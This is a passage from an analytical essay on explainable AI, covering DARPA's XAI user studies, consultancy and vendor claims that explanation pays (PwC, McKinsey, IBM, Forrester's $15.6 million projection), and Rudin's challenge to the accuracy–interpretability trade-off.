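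So the people who could best describe the agent were sometimes the worst at predicting it. Prediction probably matters more for an operator, since a good description of a drone is little use if she still sends it on the wrong mission. But counting correct predictions can be misleading. If the agent chooses an attack worth 90, this method marks users who predicted attacks worth 89 and −50 as equally wrong, although the first nearly understood the agent. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues instead used "Loss in Value", which takes account of how far off each prediction was in value.

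### Changing the procedure instead of the explanation

The Oregon State team wondered whether its agent was hard to understand because the agent had no coherent model of the game. It had learned which actions worked without learning to predict what would happen next. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe building a new agent for a game based on StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The new agent planned by predicting the next states of the game and searching through them, so the researchers could show users the tree of possible futures behind each decision.

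A study of 22 students compared the planning agent with the older kind of agent, with 11 students for each. Students who saw the planning agent made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, against 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 made at least one such remark, compared with five of the 11 in the other group. This suggests that they used the explanations more, but they also had more to talk about, because the older agent's explanation did not show what might happen after the next move. The remarks include inferences and reports of flaws, and the count doesn't show whether these were correct.

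The researchers noticed that these students had to work out how to study an AI as well as how this one behaved. The US Army had faced a similar problem with training exercises and in the 1970s developed the after-action review, in which soldiers compare what they expected with what happened and discuss why. Dodge and colleagues adapted this for AI. Before a stretch of the game, the user writes down what she thinks should happen. She then watches it, describes what the agent did, uses the explanation to work out why, and notes what she would change.

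One DARPA team tested a review procedure for finding flaws in an AI agent's reasoning on people who knew strategy games but not AI. All participants got the same explanations and looked for flaws, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < .0001). They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

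This effect is larger and more useful than any the team got from changing the explanation itself. DARPA had organised most of its programme around building better explanations, but these users improved because they had a better way of working with the existing ones. The experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed, since nobody did the review without them. Writing down expectations and checking them against a replay might help a good deal even without explanations. The procedure also takes time, so it may be practical for an operator reviewing a few missions but not for an analyst with hundreds of recommendations.

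### Pictures, X-rays and drones

Most other teams' results were less detailed. SRI International, a research institute, worked on systems that answer questions about pictures. Its explanations showed which parts of the picture the system had used and added a justification in words. Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that initial studies showed such explanations "substantially improve user task performance", but they gave no scores or numbers of participants, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was or whether it held when the system answered wrongly.

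Researchers at Rutgers University used examples to explain AI models. Their method, Bayesian teaching, starts from a model of how people learn. It searches the data for a small set of examples that would lead someone who learns that way to the AI's conclusion. If an AI labels a bird a woodpecker, a good set might include a typical woodpecker and a similar bird that the AI would label differently, so the user can see how the AI tells them apart. Examples may help users learn a distinction that would be hard to put into words.

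Gunning and Aha reported that these examples made people reason more accurately about the model when the images were unfamiliar. With familiar kinds of images, the examples helped people judge when to trust its predictions. In IHMC's model, better understanding and better-judged trust should go together, but the two results came from different experiments, so they do not show that better understanding caused better-judged trust.

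Rutgers also worked with GE Healthcare on an AI that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Turek reported that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This is valuable evidence from trained end users, and it suggests that they had learned something about how the algorithm behaves, perhaps including its mistakes. But predicting the algorithm may simply be easier than diagnosing a patient. The researchers would need to compare radiologists who saw the examples with radiologists who did not to find out whether the examples helped, and they would need to measure the diagnoses to find out whether patients benefited.

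The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) got a more discouraging result with simulated drones. Its system marked risks on a map to help users interpret a flight plan. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports that explanations of drones' past decisions had only a small effect on people's ability to work out for themselves which drone was better for a mission. The researchers came to think that, for planning problems with many possible combinations of choices, explanations would be more useful before a decision, while the person and the AI are still working on it together.

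If they are right, this weakens the case for DARPA's original plan, in which the operator would get an explanation after the mission and use it to choose the next mission. But the Oregon State reviews also took place after the agent's decisions, and they worked well, possibly because users were looking for flaws in reasoning shown on the screen, whereas PARC's users had to judge how drones would do on a mission. The Oregon State reviews also made users commit to an expectation first, which may have made them pay more attention to the explanation.

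A team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the question that DARPA had left until last, how a user corrects an error. It let people give a self-driving system written rules as advice. Turek reported that this made the simulated car safer, and that it raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. People had good reason to trust the system more, because it had become safer. They may also have liked being listened to, and a system that accepted advice without driving any better could appeal to them for the same reason.

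### Students and online workers instead of analysts

Judging by the final totals, the programme seems to have kept relying largely on students and online workers, as it had early on. About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants (85%) completed an experiment on their own, many of them on Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided only about 1,900, in person or by video call.

There is a good practical case for this. Experiments with several groups need many people, and the Oregon State study alone took 124 participants for two hours each. Few intelligence agencies would spare that much of their analysts' time to test an early prototype. Most of the test problems also needed little special knowledge. In the Oregon State experiments, the students were arguably quite close substitutes for DARPA's intended users, because an experienced player knows strategy games but not machine learning, just as the intended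 user knows her own subject but not AI. The researchers also had good reason to build their own game, because a full game of StarCraft II offers so many possible actions that participants would have noticed different decisions, making their answers hard to compare.

Games and online tasks are good tests of whether an explanation can teach people anything. They are much less informative about whether an analyst would use it on her two-hundredth item of the day, or would overrule a system if she had to justify that to her superiors. The students also lacked an analyst's months of experience with a system's usual mistakes.

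The shortage of analysts is a weaker excuse for some parts of the research, because Hoffman and colleagues thought 10 to 12 representative participants were enough for a detailed study of people's mental models. A team could have tested its explanations on a hundred students and then interviewed a dozen analysts to see whether they understood the system the same way the students did.

The design of the comparisons also limited what they could show. Gunning described to TechTalks a procedure in which a team would first test users without explanations and then test "the same or a different group" with them. If the same people do both, some will improve through practice, and that improvement will look like an effect of the explanations. Oregon State avoided this by using separate groups. But its experiment on the four explanations did not include the ordinary non-explaining system from the laboratory's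 template, so it could not show whether people would do better with a stronger agent and no explanations.

The programme also dropped its plan for common test problems in the second phase, because exploring many problems seemed more valuable. This probably produced a wider range of ideas, but it prevents anyone from using the results to rank the methods. Rutgers' examples may have worked better than PARC's maps because examples are a better form of explanation, or because images are easier to explain than drone missions.

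### What the psychologists learned

The IHMC team later criticised its own model. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey, with the computer scientist Tim Miller, wrote that the model reflected a "spoon feeding" approach, in which a system delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it. The model was still a useful list of things to measure, but a poor description of how people come to understand a machine.

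They now argued that people explain a system to themselves, and that a machine's explanation helps only by giving them material for doing so. Users should therefore be able to try cases, see the system fail and compare similar cases that it treats differently. Such comparisons may help only if users already know how the system normally behaves. An analyst who has never seen it identify a truck correctly will not learn much from seeing it narrowly miss one.

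This also changes when an explanation should appear. Some early interfaces displayed reasons next to every output, but people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them or gets in their way. The Oregon State results fit this, since at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted the agent correctly at four of the 14 decisions. Anderson and colleagues suggested letting users ask for explanations when they need them, but a user who doesn't realise the system is wrong has no reason to ask.

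Not everyone will use an explanation they are shown. The psychologists cite a nutrition experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation, apparently because they had to think for themselves. They also believe that trust never settles at a correct level. It can collapse when a system makes a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a turtle with a rifle, so a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment will miss much of how trust changed.

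For future experiments, the team recommended asking people to give reasons for their predictions and say how confident they are, because a correct prediction may be a lucky guess. It also recommended testing rare and strange cases as well as typical ones, and involving domain experts and people who resemble the eventual users. These recommendations come mostly from older research on learning and the team's experience of advising the programme. The best support from the programme's own experiments is the success of the after-action review, which required users to predict, check and explain. But Dodge and colleagues did not test these steps separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

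### The software

DARPA also wanted the teams to leave behind software that other people could use, so the teams put code, papers and reports into a public collection, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Some of the tools suit developers better than the end users the programme was meant for. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, built one for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which somebody has secretly trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the picture. The tool generates altered images that hint at the trigger, and a person then tests the likely candidates. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone.

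A developer can reuse code like this, but an explanation that helped one team's users may not help hers. In the Oregon State game, the same bars and maps helped people with some decisions and hindered them with others, with the same agent and within two hours.

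## How consultancies and vendors argued that explanation pays

Before DARPA's teams had finished their experiments, consultancies and software companies were telling executives that explainable AI would make them money. *Explainable AI*, a PwC white paper subtitled "Driving business value through greater understanding", makes one of the most detailed cases. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, says in the conclusion that it helps clients build explainable systems and assesses whether clients' systems meet its standards. It therefore earns money if readers decide they need either service.

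The consultancy McKinsey made a similar case in *Why businesses need explainable AI* (2022) and *Building AI trust* (2024), which advise companies to set up committees, hire specialists and invest in tools. IBM sold such tools as part of its Cloud Pak for Data platform. These firms have watched many companies try to use AI and may be right that explanation pays, but they had little reason to look for cases where it wasted money.

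Consultancies and vendors claim that explanation can make money in four ways. It might help developers find faults in a model, persuade people to use it, suggest actions that raise revenue, or keep the company out of legal trouble. These claims need different evidence, but the white papers tend not to distinguish between them.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion question

PwC published its paper in British and Middle Eastern editions. The Middle Eastern edition has a 2019 copyright, but the text is probably a little older, because its newest references are from 2017 and it describes the obligations that the EU's data protection law, in force since May 2018, "is likely to create".

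PwC opens with its own estimate that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world's GDP by 2030. It then asks what companies should do "if capitalising on the $15 trillion AI opportunity depends on understanding and trust". The estimate covers all AI, explained or not. PwC does not estimate how much of that money companies would lose without explanations, so the figure does not show what explanation is worth.

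PwC is more careful in the rest of the paper. It considers an opaque but accurate model "the commercially optimal approach" for an online shop's product recommendations. It observes that most business AI of the time chose adverts, products, posts and search results, for which "the 'why' doesn't matter, as long as revenue is optimised". It later criticises developers who care only about accuracy, but it doesn't retract this point. A viewer loses a few pounds or half an hour to a bad film recommendation, and few people would want the recommendation explained.

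PwC offers six criteria for deciding how much explanation a use of AI needs:

- Revenue: what a single prediction is worth, plus the value of knowing why the model made it and of seeing patterns across many predictions.
- Rate: how many decisions the system makes, which might be two billion a day or three a month.
- Rigour: how accurate the system is and how well it copes with new data.
- Regulation: what the law allows and how much checking it demands.
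- Reputation: how far the system could damage the company's standing.
- Risk: the harm a bad outcome could do beyond its immediate consequences, for instance to staff or customers.

A lender's model would score high on regulation, reputation and probably revenue, since one bad loan is expensive. A shop's recommender would score high on rate and little else. PwC then compares the explanation a use needs with what the company can currently provide. A company that can explain more than it needs to can give up some explainability for accuracy, and one that can explain too little has to give up some accuracy. This assumes that more of one means less of the other, which PwC illustrates with DARPA's chart.

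PwC's criteria are a sensible way to start a discussion, and using them is better than demanding explanations for everything. But PwC describes no scale or weights for them, so a client who wants a score presumably has to hire PwC, and two people could assess the same model and disagree.

PwC's paper also lists eight benefits of explanation, in four pairs, but puts no monetary value on any of them. Explanation is supposed to improve a model's performance and people's decisions, help a company keep control and stay safe, maintain trust and ethics, and meet accountability and regulatory requirements.

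### Finding faults

The best example in PwC's paper comes from a hospital study of the 1990s. Researchers trained models on past records to decide which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted. The models learned that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, and so could stay at home. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively.

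An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, because developers normally test a model on records they held back from training, and the held-back patients with asthma had received the same extra care. The researchers noticed it because one of the models consisted of rules they could read, and a doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" knows at once that something is wrong.

PwC concludes that even a rough explanation can catch dangerous shortcuts. That seems right, and it fits the case of the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues caught relying on the word "Posting". But the hospital case supports interpretable models more directly than it supports the post hoc tools that take up most of PwC's technical pages. The most accurate model in the study was a neural network, which had learned the same false pattern in a form nobody could read. LIME or SHAP might have exposed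 the pattern if someone with medical knowledge had looked at the right patients.

McKinsey describes an unnamed car insurer that used SHAP and found that certain combinations of driver and vehicle carried more risk. The insurer adjusted its risk models, and their performance "improved significantly", though McKinsey doesn't say by how much. This is a good use of feature attribution because the insurer needed only better predictions. If young drivers of a certain van have more accidents, the insurer can charge them more without knowing whether the van causes the accidents.

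PwC's other example of better performance is much weaker. The firm says DeepMind could not have fully optimised AlphaGo, its program for playing Go, if the program had been a black box. On the same page, it says a later version, AlphaGo Zero, mastered the game by playing against itself without human input. If so, AlphaGo Zero is evidence that a system can become very good without anybody following its reasoning.

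Of the four claims, this one has the most convincing examples. The beneficiary is usually the developer, whom DARPA had left out of its programme because tools for developers already existed. The return varies widely and is hard to see in a company's accounts because it consists of avoided losses. A bank that discovers why its fraud detector keeps blocking honest customers might save a lot of money, while another company might examine a sound model for a month and find no faults.

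### Persuading people to use it

PwC argues that a company can put AI to use sooner and in more places when people have more confidence in it. McKinsey warns that even the best systems "will gather dust" if their intended users don't understand the basis for the recommendations. Its example is a sales team that trusts its gut over a black box's recommendation of what to offer a customer next. McKinsey argues that explaining the recommendation will make the salespeople more confident about following it.

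The argument holds only if explanations improve understanding, or at least the feeling of it, and if that raises trust, trust raises use, and use raises profit. The psychologists who advised DARPA treated a similar sequence as hypotheses to test, but McKinsey presents the steps as common sense and cites no experiment for them.

The last step depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose that salespeople using their own judgement sell to 20 customers in 100, and that following the software would raise this to 25 in cities but lower it to 15 in the countryside, where the software has little data. Good explanations would encourage city staff to follow the software and rural staff to rely on their own judgement. Explanations that were merely persuasive would increase use everywhere. A company that measured adoption would count the persuasive explanations as the bigger success, although they would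 be losing it sales in the countryside.

PwC goes further and suggests that once people have faith in one system, they will more easily trust others "that they may not have seen". This is close to the opposite of what DARPA meant by appropriate trust, where the user learns when a particular system fails, though it may be reasonable if the same careful team built all the systems.

The white papers acknowledge that an explanation does not always justify trust. McKinsey warns that some tools infer the reasons for an output only from outputs, and that if they get the reasons wrong, "users' confidence in the system output might be unwarranted". The analyst firm KuppingerCole writes more bluntly that being explainable does not make a model trustworthy. Its example is a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. The explanation correctly exposed this flaw, which gave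 people a reason not to trust the model.

A company that took this seriously would expect explanations to reduce the use of some of its systems, and would count the reduction as part of the return. Only trials inside companies can show whether explanations raise use and sales overall.

### The customer who waited 47 minutes

PwC's most appealing argument is that the reason for a prediction can be worth more than the prediction. A phone company's model might predict with 90% accuracy that a customer will leave next month. The company could offer him a discount, but that would be wasted if he doesn't care about the price. If the model also shows that he will leave because he spent "47 minutes waiting for customer service" over the past year, PwC concludes that fixing customer service is "by far the better strategy".

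A feature attribution can't support that "because". It can show that the model used the 47 minutes to make its prediction, but not that Joe would stay if the company answered the phone faster.

Here is an invented case in which he would not. A company has 2,000 customers, half of whom spent a long time on hold last year. Customers with a faulty router ring customer service a lot.

| | Long time on hold | Little or no time on hold |
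|---|---|---|
| Faulty router | 280 of 800 left (35%) | 35 of 100 left (35%) |
| Working router | 20 of 200 left (10%) | 90 of 900 left (10%) |
| All customers | 300 of 1,000 left (30%) | 125 of 1,000 left (12.5%) |

Customers who waited a long time were more than twice as likely to leave. If the model has data on waiting times but not on routers, waiting time will be an excellent predictor, and SHAP will correctly give it a high score. But among customers with faulty routers, those who waited a long time were no more likely to leave than those who didn't, and the same was true among customers with working routers. Spending heavily on call centre staff would therefore not keep any more customers, so the company should replace the faulty routers instead.

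The attribution in this example is completely faithful to the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about customers. Counterfactual explanations have the same limit. It can be true that the model would have predicted Joe would stay after five minutes on hold, even if the real Joe would have left anyway.

PwC's paper itself warns that when inputs are correlated, the explanation can hide the factor behind them and lead the user to "an incorrect conclusion". Its hospital example involves the same error with higher stakes. Asthma predicted survival among pneumonia patients, just as waiting predicts departure, but nobody would conclude that asthma helps them survive.

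Other examples in these papers also treat the factors that predict an outcome as ways to change it. PwC imagines a retailer that predicts each shop's sales from factors such as location, weather and opening hours, finds the "main drivers", and uses them to increase revenue. Yet shops with long opening hours may sell more because the retailer keeps its busiest shops open longest. McKinsey writes that an explanation of why customers are likely to leave "can reveal the most effective ways for the business to intervene".

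This claim has some merit if "reveal" means "suggest". A manager with fifty possible reasons for losing customers could reasonably start with the ones the model relies on. The company could then put a random half of its callers at the front of the queue for six months and see whether more customers stay than in the other half. If they do, the company has a reason to hire staff. The attribution helped suggest the idea, but the evidence comes from the trial, and the business case should include the trial's cost.

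### Staying out of legal trouble

Where the law requires an explanation, the business case is simple, because a company has to provide one or stop using the model. McKinsey cites a bulletin from California's insurance department that requires insurers to explain adverse decisions based on complex algorithms. But compliance won't make explanation the "competitive differentiator" that PwC promises unless a company can comply more cheaply or faster than its competitors, which face the same requirement.

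The firms also claim more broadly that explanation protects companies from fines and scandals over biased models. It can help a lender, for example, to learn that postcodes account for many of its refusals, because it can then check whether they are standing in for race. But McKinsey's claim that explainability "ensures that hiring decisions are fair" is too strong, because even when an explanation reveals an unfair criterion, someone has to notice it and change the model. A company that records its explanations without acting on them may only have created a record of its own fault.

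These papers include no estimate of how likely a fine is or how large it would be, so a reader can't compare the protection with its price. PwC does mention that opening a black box for users could give away valuable intellectual property, a risk that advocates often leave out.

### What executives said when asked

In 2019 three PwC executives, Rao, Palaci and Chow, reported in *This is what the world's CEOs really think of AI* that 84% of chief executives agreed that AI-based decisions need to be explainable to be trusted. The article then recommends PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit.

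The 84% figure shows what chief executives think sounds right. They could agree with the statement without committing to anything, and it doesn't specify which decisions need explaining or to whom. Many of them presumably trust spam filters that don't explain their decisions. The result resembles the survey in which physicians rated explanation as the most important feature of a medical program. Both surveys are good evidence that a market exists, but they didn't test whether explanations help the people who receive them.

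IBM commissioned its own survey from the polling company Morning Consult, which questioned 750 American IT decision-makers working in AI in October 2020. IBM's summary, *Scaling AI, Not Risks*, says a lack of trust keeps many models from getting past the trial stage. But only 25% of respondents reported problems with trust or explainability when putting models into production. More (47%) complained about governance tools that don't work across all their data environments, a problem IBM's platform was designed to solve. And 84% agreed that consumers are more likely to choose companies that are transparent about their AI, though this was a guess by people who work in AI. IBM (2021) linked to the survey when it announced new features for its Watson software the following April.

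McKinsey linked explainability to earnings. It found that companies attributing at least 20% of their EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI were more likely than others to follow practices that enable explainability. It also found that organisations that had built "digital trust" with consumers, for instance by making AI explainable, were more likely to see revenue and EBIT grow by 10% or more a year.

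These are correlations, and the McKinsey article does not report their size. Explainability may have helped the companies earn more, but earning more from AI may also have led them to invest in explainability. A bank that makes a fifth of its profit from AI has more models to look after, more regulators asking about them, and more money for staff who can answer. Well-managed companies may also do well at both. "Digital trust" covers much more than explanation, so a company could gain it by protecting its customers' data.

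By 2024 the emphasis had moved to risk. McKinsey reported from its own survey, *The state of AI in early 2024*, that 40% of respondents had identified explainability as "a key risk" in adopting generative AI, while 17% were working to mitigate it. Its article doesn't give figures for any other risk, so readers can't judge how important this one was by comparison. McKinsey treats the gap between 40% and 17% as having "raised the need" for explainable AI, and then says demand is certainly rising. Another possible explanation is that most of the worried companies had looked at the available tools and decided they weren't worth buying.

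### How Forrester got to $15.6 million

The most specific figure comes from Forrester Consulting's *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Explainable AI And Model Monitoring* (2020), a study that IBM commissioned on the value of its own platform. IBM supplied the names of four customers using a pilot or beta version of the software: a healthcare and insurance company, a financial firm and two consultancies. Forrester interviewed them and invented a composite company with $2 billion in annual revenue, 8,000 employees and 15 data scientists. It projected that the software would add $4.1 million to $15.6 million to this company's profit over three years.

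Forrester published its calculation tables, so anyone can follow the sum. This is how it works for the first year:

| First year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models the staff can develop without the software | 50 | 50 |
| Models they can develop with it | 77 | 90 |
| Share of models put into use without it | 5% | 5% |
| Share put into use with it | 10% | 20% |
| Extra models in use (rounded) | 5 | 16 |
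| Extra profit, at $200,000 per model | $1,000,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Added profit from better accuracy (15% or 30%) | $150,000 | $960,000 |
| Total | $1,150,000 | $4,160,000 |

The totals grow as the company doubles its number of data scientists to 30 by the third year. Forrester then reduces later profits by 10% a year, because money received later is worth less, which gives totals of $4.1 million and $15.6 million.

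The staff can develop more models because the software cuts the work of monitoring existing ones by 35% to 50%. It does this by automating reports and letting lower-paid staff do the checking, which has little to do with explaining decisions. Removing the monitoring saving from Forrester's calculation, and leaving everything else the same, cuts the three-year total by roughly half, to about $2.0 million in the low case and $6.9 million in the high one.

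Forrester attributes the other gains, a larger share of models in use and better accuracy, to "monitoring, governance, and explainability" together. The tables give no separate figure for explainability, so it could account for most of these gains or none of them.

The starting figure of 50 models is also odd. Forrester gets it by dividing 15 data scientists by 0.3, the share of a data scientist's time that it assumes each model in use takes up. But it also assumes that only 5% of the 50 models, or two or three, ever go into use. Monitoring three models would occupy one person, and the other 14 could develop 84 models a year at Forrester's rate of one per person every two months. The figure of 50 makes sense only if the staff also monitor about 47 models that are never used. Forrester acknowledges simplifying this part of the calculation.

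Correcting this wouldn't necessarily lower the total by much. If the staff could develop 84 models all along, raising the share in use from 5% to 10% would add about four models, compared with Forrester's five. But nearly all the benefit would then depend on that increase. It is the most important assumption in the study, and also the one that explanation could plausibly affect, if managers really were refusing to use models they couldn't understand. Forrester's evidence for it is four conversations with customers who were still trying out the product.

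The accuracy gain is even less reliable, because Forrester counts a 15% improvement in accuracy as 15% more profit, and there is no general reason for the two to rise together. The financial firm's data scientist told Forrester that a 1% improvement "frees up millions of dollars for us to lend or invest", but money available to lend is not profit.

The composite company also starts with no monitoring tool. LIME and SHAP were free to download by then, and a company already using them would gain less. Even the high estimate is only $19.2 million over three years before discounting, or about 0.3% of the company's revenue.

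The study's biggest omission is cost. Forrester defines return on investment (ROI) as benefits minus costs, divided by costs, but notes that it did not evaluate costs, so the study does not calculate an ROI. In a product brief the next year, IBM still invited customers to "see the ROI of explainable AI in this Forrester study".

Zoho, a business software company, writes in *The value of explainable AI* that some companies using explainable AI improved their models' accuracy and saw "a nearly 4x growth in profits". It names no source. The claim might be a garbled version of Forrester's range, whose top is 3.8 times its bottom, but that is a guess. As written, it would mean that better explanations raised a company's profits from $10 million to nearly $40 million or $50 million, depending on how "4x growth" is read, which would be an extraordinary gain.

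The software company InRule commissioned Forrester Consulting's *The End Of AI Ambiguity* (2022), which presents explainable AI combined with automation as a way to reduce bias, complexity and costs.

### What can be said for the white papers

Executives decide whether a company spends money on explaining its models, so someone has to make the financial case to them. A developer who worries that a hospital model has learned something absurd about asthma may make no progress until a manager sees how large the risk is. If PwC's paper persuaded a few companies to inspect their models before using them, it may have done more practical good than a better-argued paper that no manager read.

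The papers are also more open about the limits of explanation than their titles suggest. PwC admits that lists of important inputs largely ignore interactions between them, that some problems can't be reduced to a handful of factors, and that demanding explanations for every decision could produce worse systems. It notes that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable too. It also concedes that patients may one day accept an AI's diagnosis without an explanation, once there is enough evidence that it outperforms doctors. DARPA's solicitation gave less space to this argument from track record.

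Forrester Consulting disclosed who paid, advised readers to use their own estimates, and printed every assumption. Most vendors' claims can't be checked at all.

McKinsey considered a wider range of people than DARPA did. It distinguishes six groups who need explanations: executives, the people who govern a company's AI, business users, affected users, regulators and developers. DARPA had concentrated on the military equivalent of business users. McKinsey includes affected users, such as refused loan applicants, but writes far more about what the bank gains.

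Consultancies and vendors tend to be less candid when they make the financial case, though. PwC acknowledges that correlated inputs can mislead, but it does so six pages before the example of Joe Bloggs and his 47 minutes, not alongside it.

### From the operator to the stakeholder, and then to the agent

DARPA asked whether a person working with a system would understand it well enough to know when it would fail. The consultants mostly asked whether stakeholders, from customers to regulators, would feel confident about a company's AI. PwC writes that managers need interpretability "to gain comfort and build confidence that they should deploy the system". When a system does something unexpected, an operator can discover that she misunderstood it, but there is no similar test for a manager's comfort.

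DARPA was partly responsible, since it had also written in its budget document about senior leaders feeling confident enough to deploy AI. Both ideas appear in IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026). IBM borrows DARPA's sentence about future soldiers who must "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machines. A few lines earlier, it describes the benefit as "helping the end user trust that the AI is making good decisions", and only then asks when people can trust a decision and how the system can correct errors. IBM also wrongly presents LIME as a technique for determining how accurate a model's predictions are. LIME approximates the reasons for a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

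Generative AI made it harder to argue that explanation pays. McKinsey opened its 2024 article with the dangers of generative AI, such as invented facts, but its examples of explanation all involve older kinds of model, which predict which employees will resign, score loan applications or assess patients. A loan officer can use a list of which inputs raised a risk score, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's three-page answer.

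The sellers have since moved towards governance, meaning the rules, records and controls around a system. BizTech Magazine (2025) reported that IBM offered banks oversight of a model throughout its life, in line with audit requirements and new AI regulations. By then, IBM was also advertising a Forrester ranking of AI governance products. Its 2021 brief had directed readers to a web page on explainable AI. A 2026 version of that page does not mention the Forrester profits and instead advertises governance software and help with the EU's AI Act.

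IBM's *The AI ethics trust engine* reports a new correlation: the quarter of companies spending the largest share of their AI budget on ethics had 30% higher operating profit from AI than the quarter spending the smallest. Using a share of the budget is an improvement because it doesn't simply pick out the biggest companies. But successful AI projects could still be paying for the ethics teams, and ethics is an even broader category than explanation.

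McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* reflects a shift in focus from explainability, which its text does not mention, to agents, systems that take actions on their own. Agents can go wrong by "doing the wrong thing" as well as by saying it. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and found that companies that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had added over 5% to their EBIT. McKinsey calls the spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation", but companies that spend this much are probably large and have probably spent much more on AI itself. The respondents were also responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so they had reason to think the money was well spent.

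The change of subject makes some sense. If an agent can issue refunds, a $100 limit and a log of every payment may protect a company more than an explanation of why the agent paid a particular customer. But the company can't learn from the limit which customers the agent tends to misjudge, and DARPA's question about when a system fails matters more when nobody checks each decision.

Survey data on AI agents also cast doubt on the claim that people won't use what they don't trust. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted the agents.

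## Does a more explainable model have to be less accurate?

PwC's advice on trading accuracy for explainability drew on a chart that David Gunning had shown to prospective bidders in August 2016. If the chart is right, a lender that switches to a model its staff can follow will make more bad loans. Otherwise, the lender may be using an opaque model without gaining any accuracy.

### A chart without numbers

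The chart in DARPA's slides places the names of 15 kinds of model between two axes, prediction accuracy and explainability. Neither axis has a scale, and explainability is labelled "notional". According to the solicitation, the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate.

Gunning used the chart to set a goal, since the programme was meant to produce models that were both explainable and accurate.

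PwC reprinted the chart as "Relative explainability of learning algorithms", credited it to DARPA, and used it as a guide to choosing among existing models. It added a rule of thumb that more complex models are more accurate but less interpretable. Three pages later, PwC called random forests "highly interpretable models with high accuracy", although DARPA had listed them among the opaque techniques. PwC meant that software can add up how much each input matters across all the trees, but that is a post hoc explanation, and almost any model is interpretable by that standard.

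In 2022, McKinsey wrote that simplifying a model might make it less accurate in "some—not all—cases". A team can sometimes work out what drives a complex model's predictions and then get equally good results from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability.

To draw the chart from data, researchers would have to train every kind of model on the same datasets with equal care and measure accuracy on new cases, which they do routinely. They would also have to measure explainability, for instance by asking people to predict each model's output. This is harder because explainability varies within a family of models. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions in a row has at most eight endpoints, while one with ten has up to 1,024. Each family would therefore need many points on the chart, and each kind of problem would need its own chart.

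Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) offer a method that searches for models that are both accurate and simple. It measures simplicity by how few inputs a model uses, how few of them interact, and how few have an effect that changes direction, such as a risk that falls with age and then rises. These measures describe the model and don't test whether people understand it.

One version of the trade-off follows from logic. A decision tree with ten questions can represent any rule that a tree with three can, so the best small tree cannot fit the training data better than the best large one. But the small tree may be more accurate on new cases, because a large tree can also learn chance patterns in the training data. Only a test on new cases can show which is more accurate in use.

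### Rudin's objection

Rudin called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She pointed out that DARPA had not drawn its chart from data, and that it was unclear which algorithms such a chart should compare. It would be unfair, for example, to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference in accuracy to interpretability.

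Her claim is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of late payments. She wrote that complex models often do no better than much simpler ones on well-prepared data of this kind.

Rudin also objected to judging models on a fixed dataset. In practice, people look at a model's results, notice something wrong with the data, fix it and train the model again, and they can do this better if they can read the model. She had worked on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, using free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. She doesn't say how large these were, but her explanation is plausible. The hospital researchers had noticed their asthma problem in the same way.

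One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. Using data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

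The two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, so a secret model may be no better than a few lines that anyone can read. This is weaker evidence against DARPA's chart, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Future arrests may also be so hard to predict that no model could do much better.

A long list of inputs can reduce accuracy. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

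CORELS does allow for a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is how much accuracy the user would give up to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose that three rules get 34% of cases wrong and ten rules get 30% wrong. With λ at 0.01, the short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so CORELS prefers the short list. With λ at 0.005, the long list wins by 0.350 to 0.355. If Rudin is right, the difference in error rates is often close to zero, and the user gives up almost nothing by choosing the short list.

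### The loan competition of 2018

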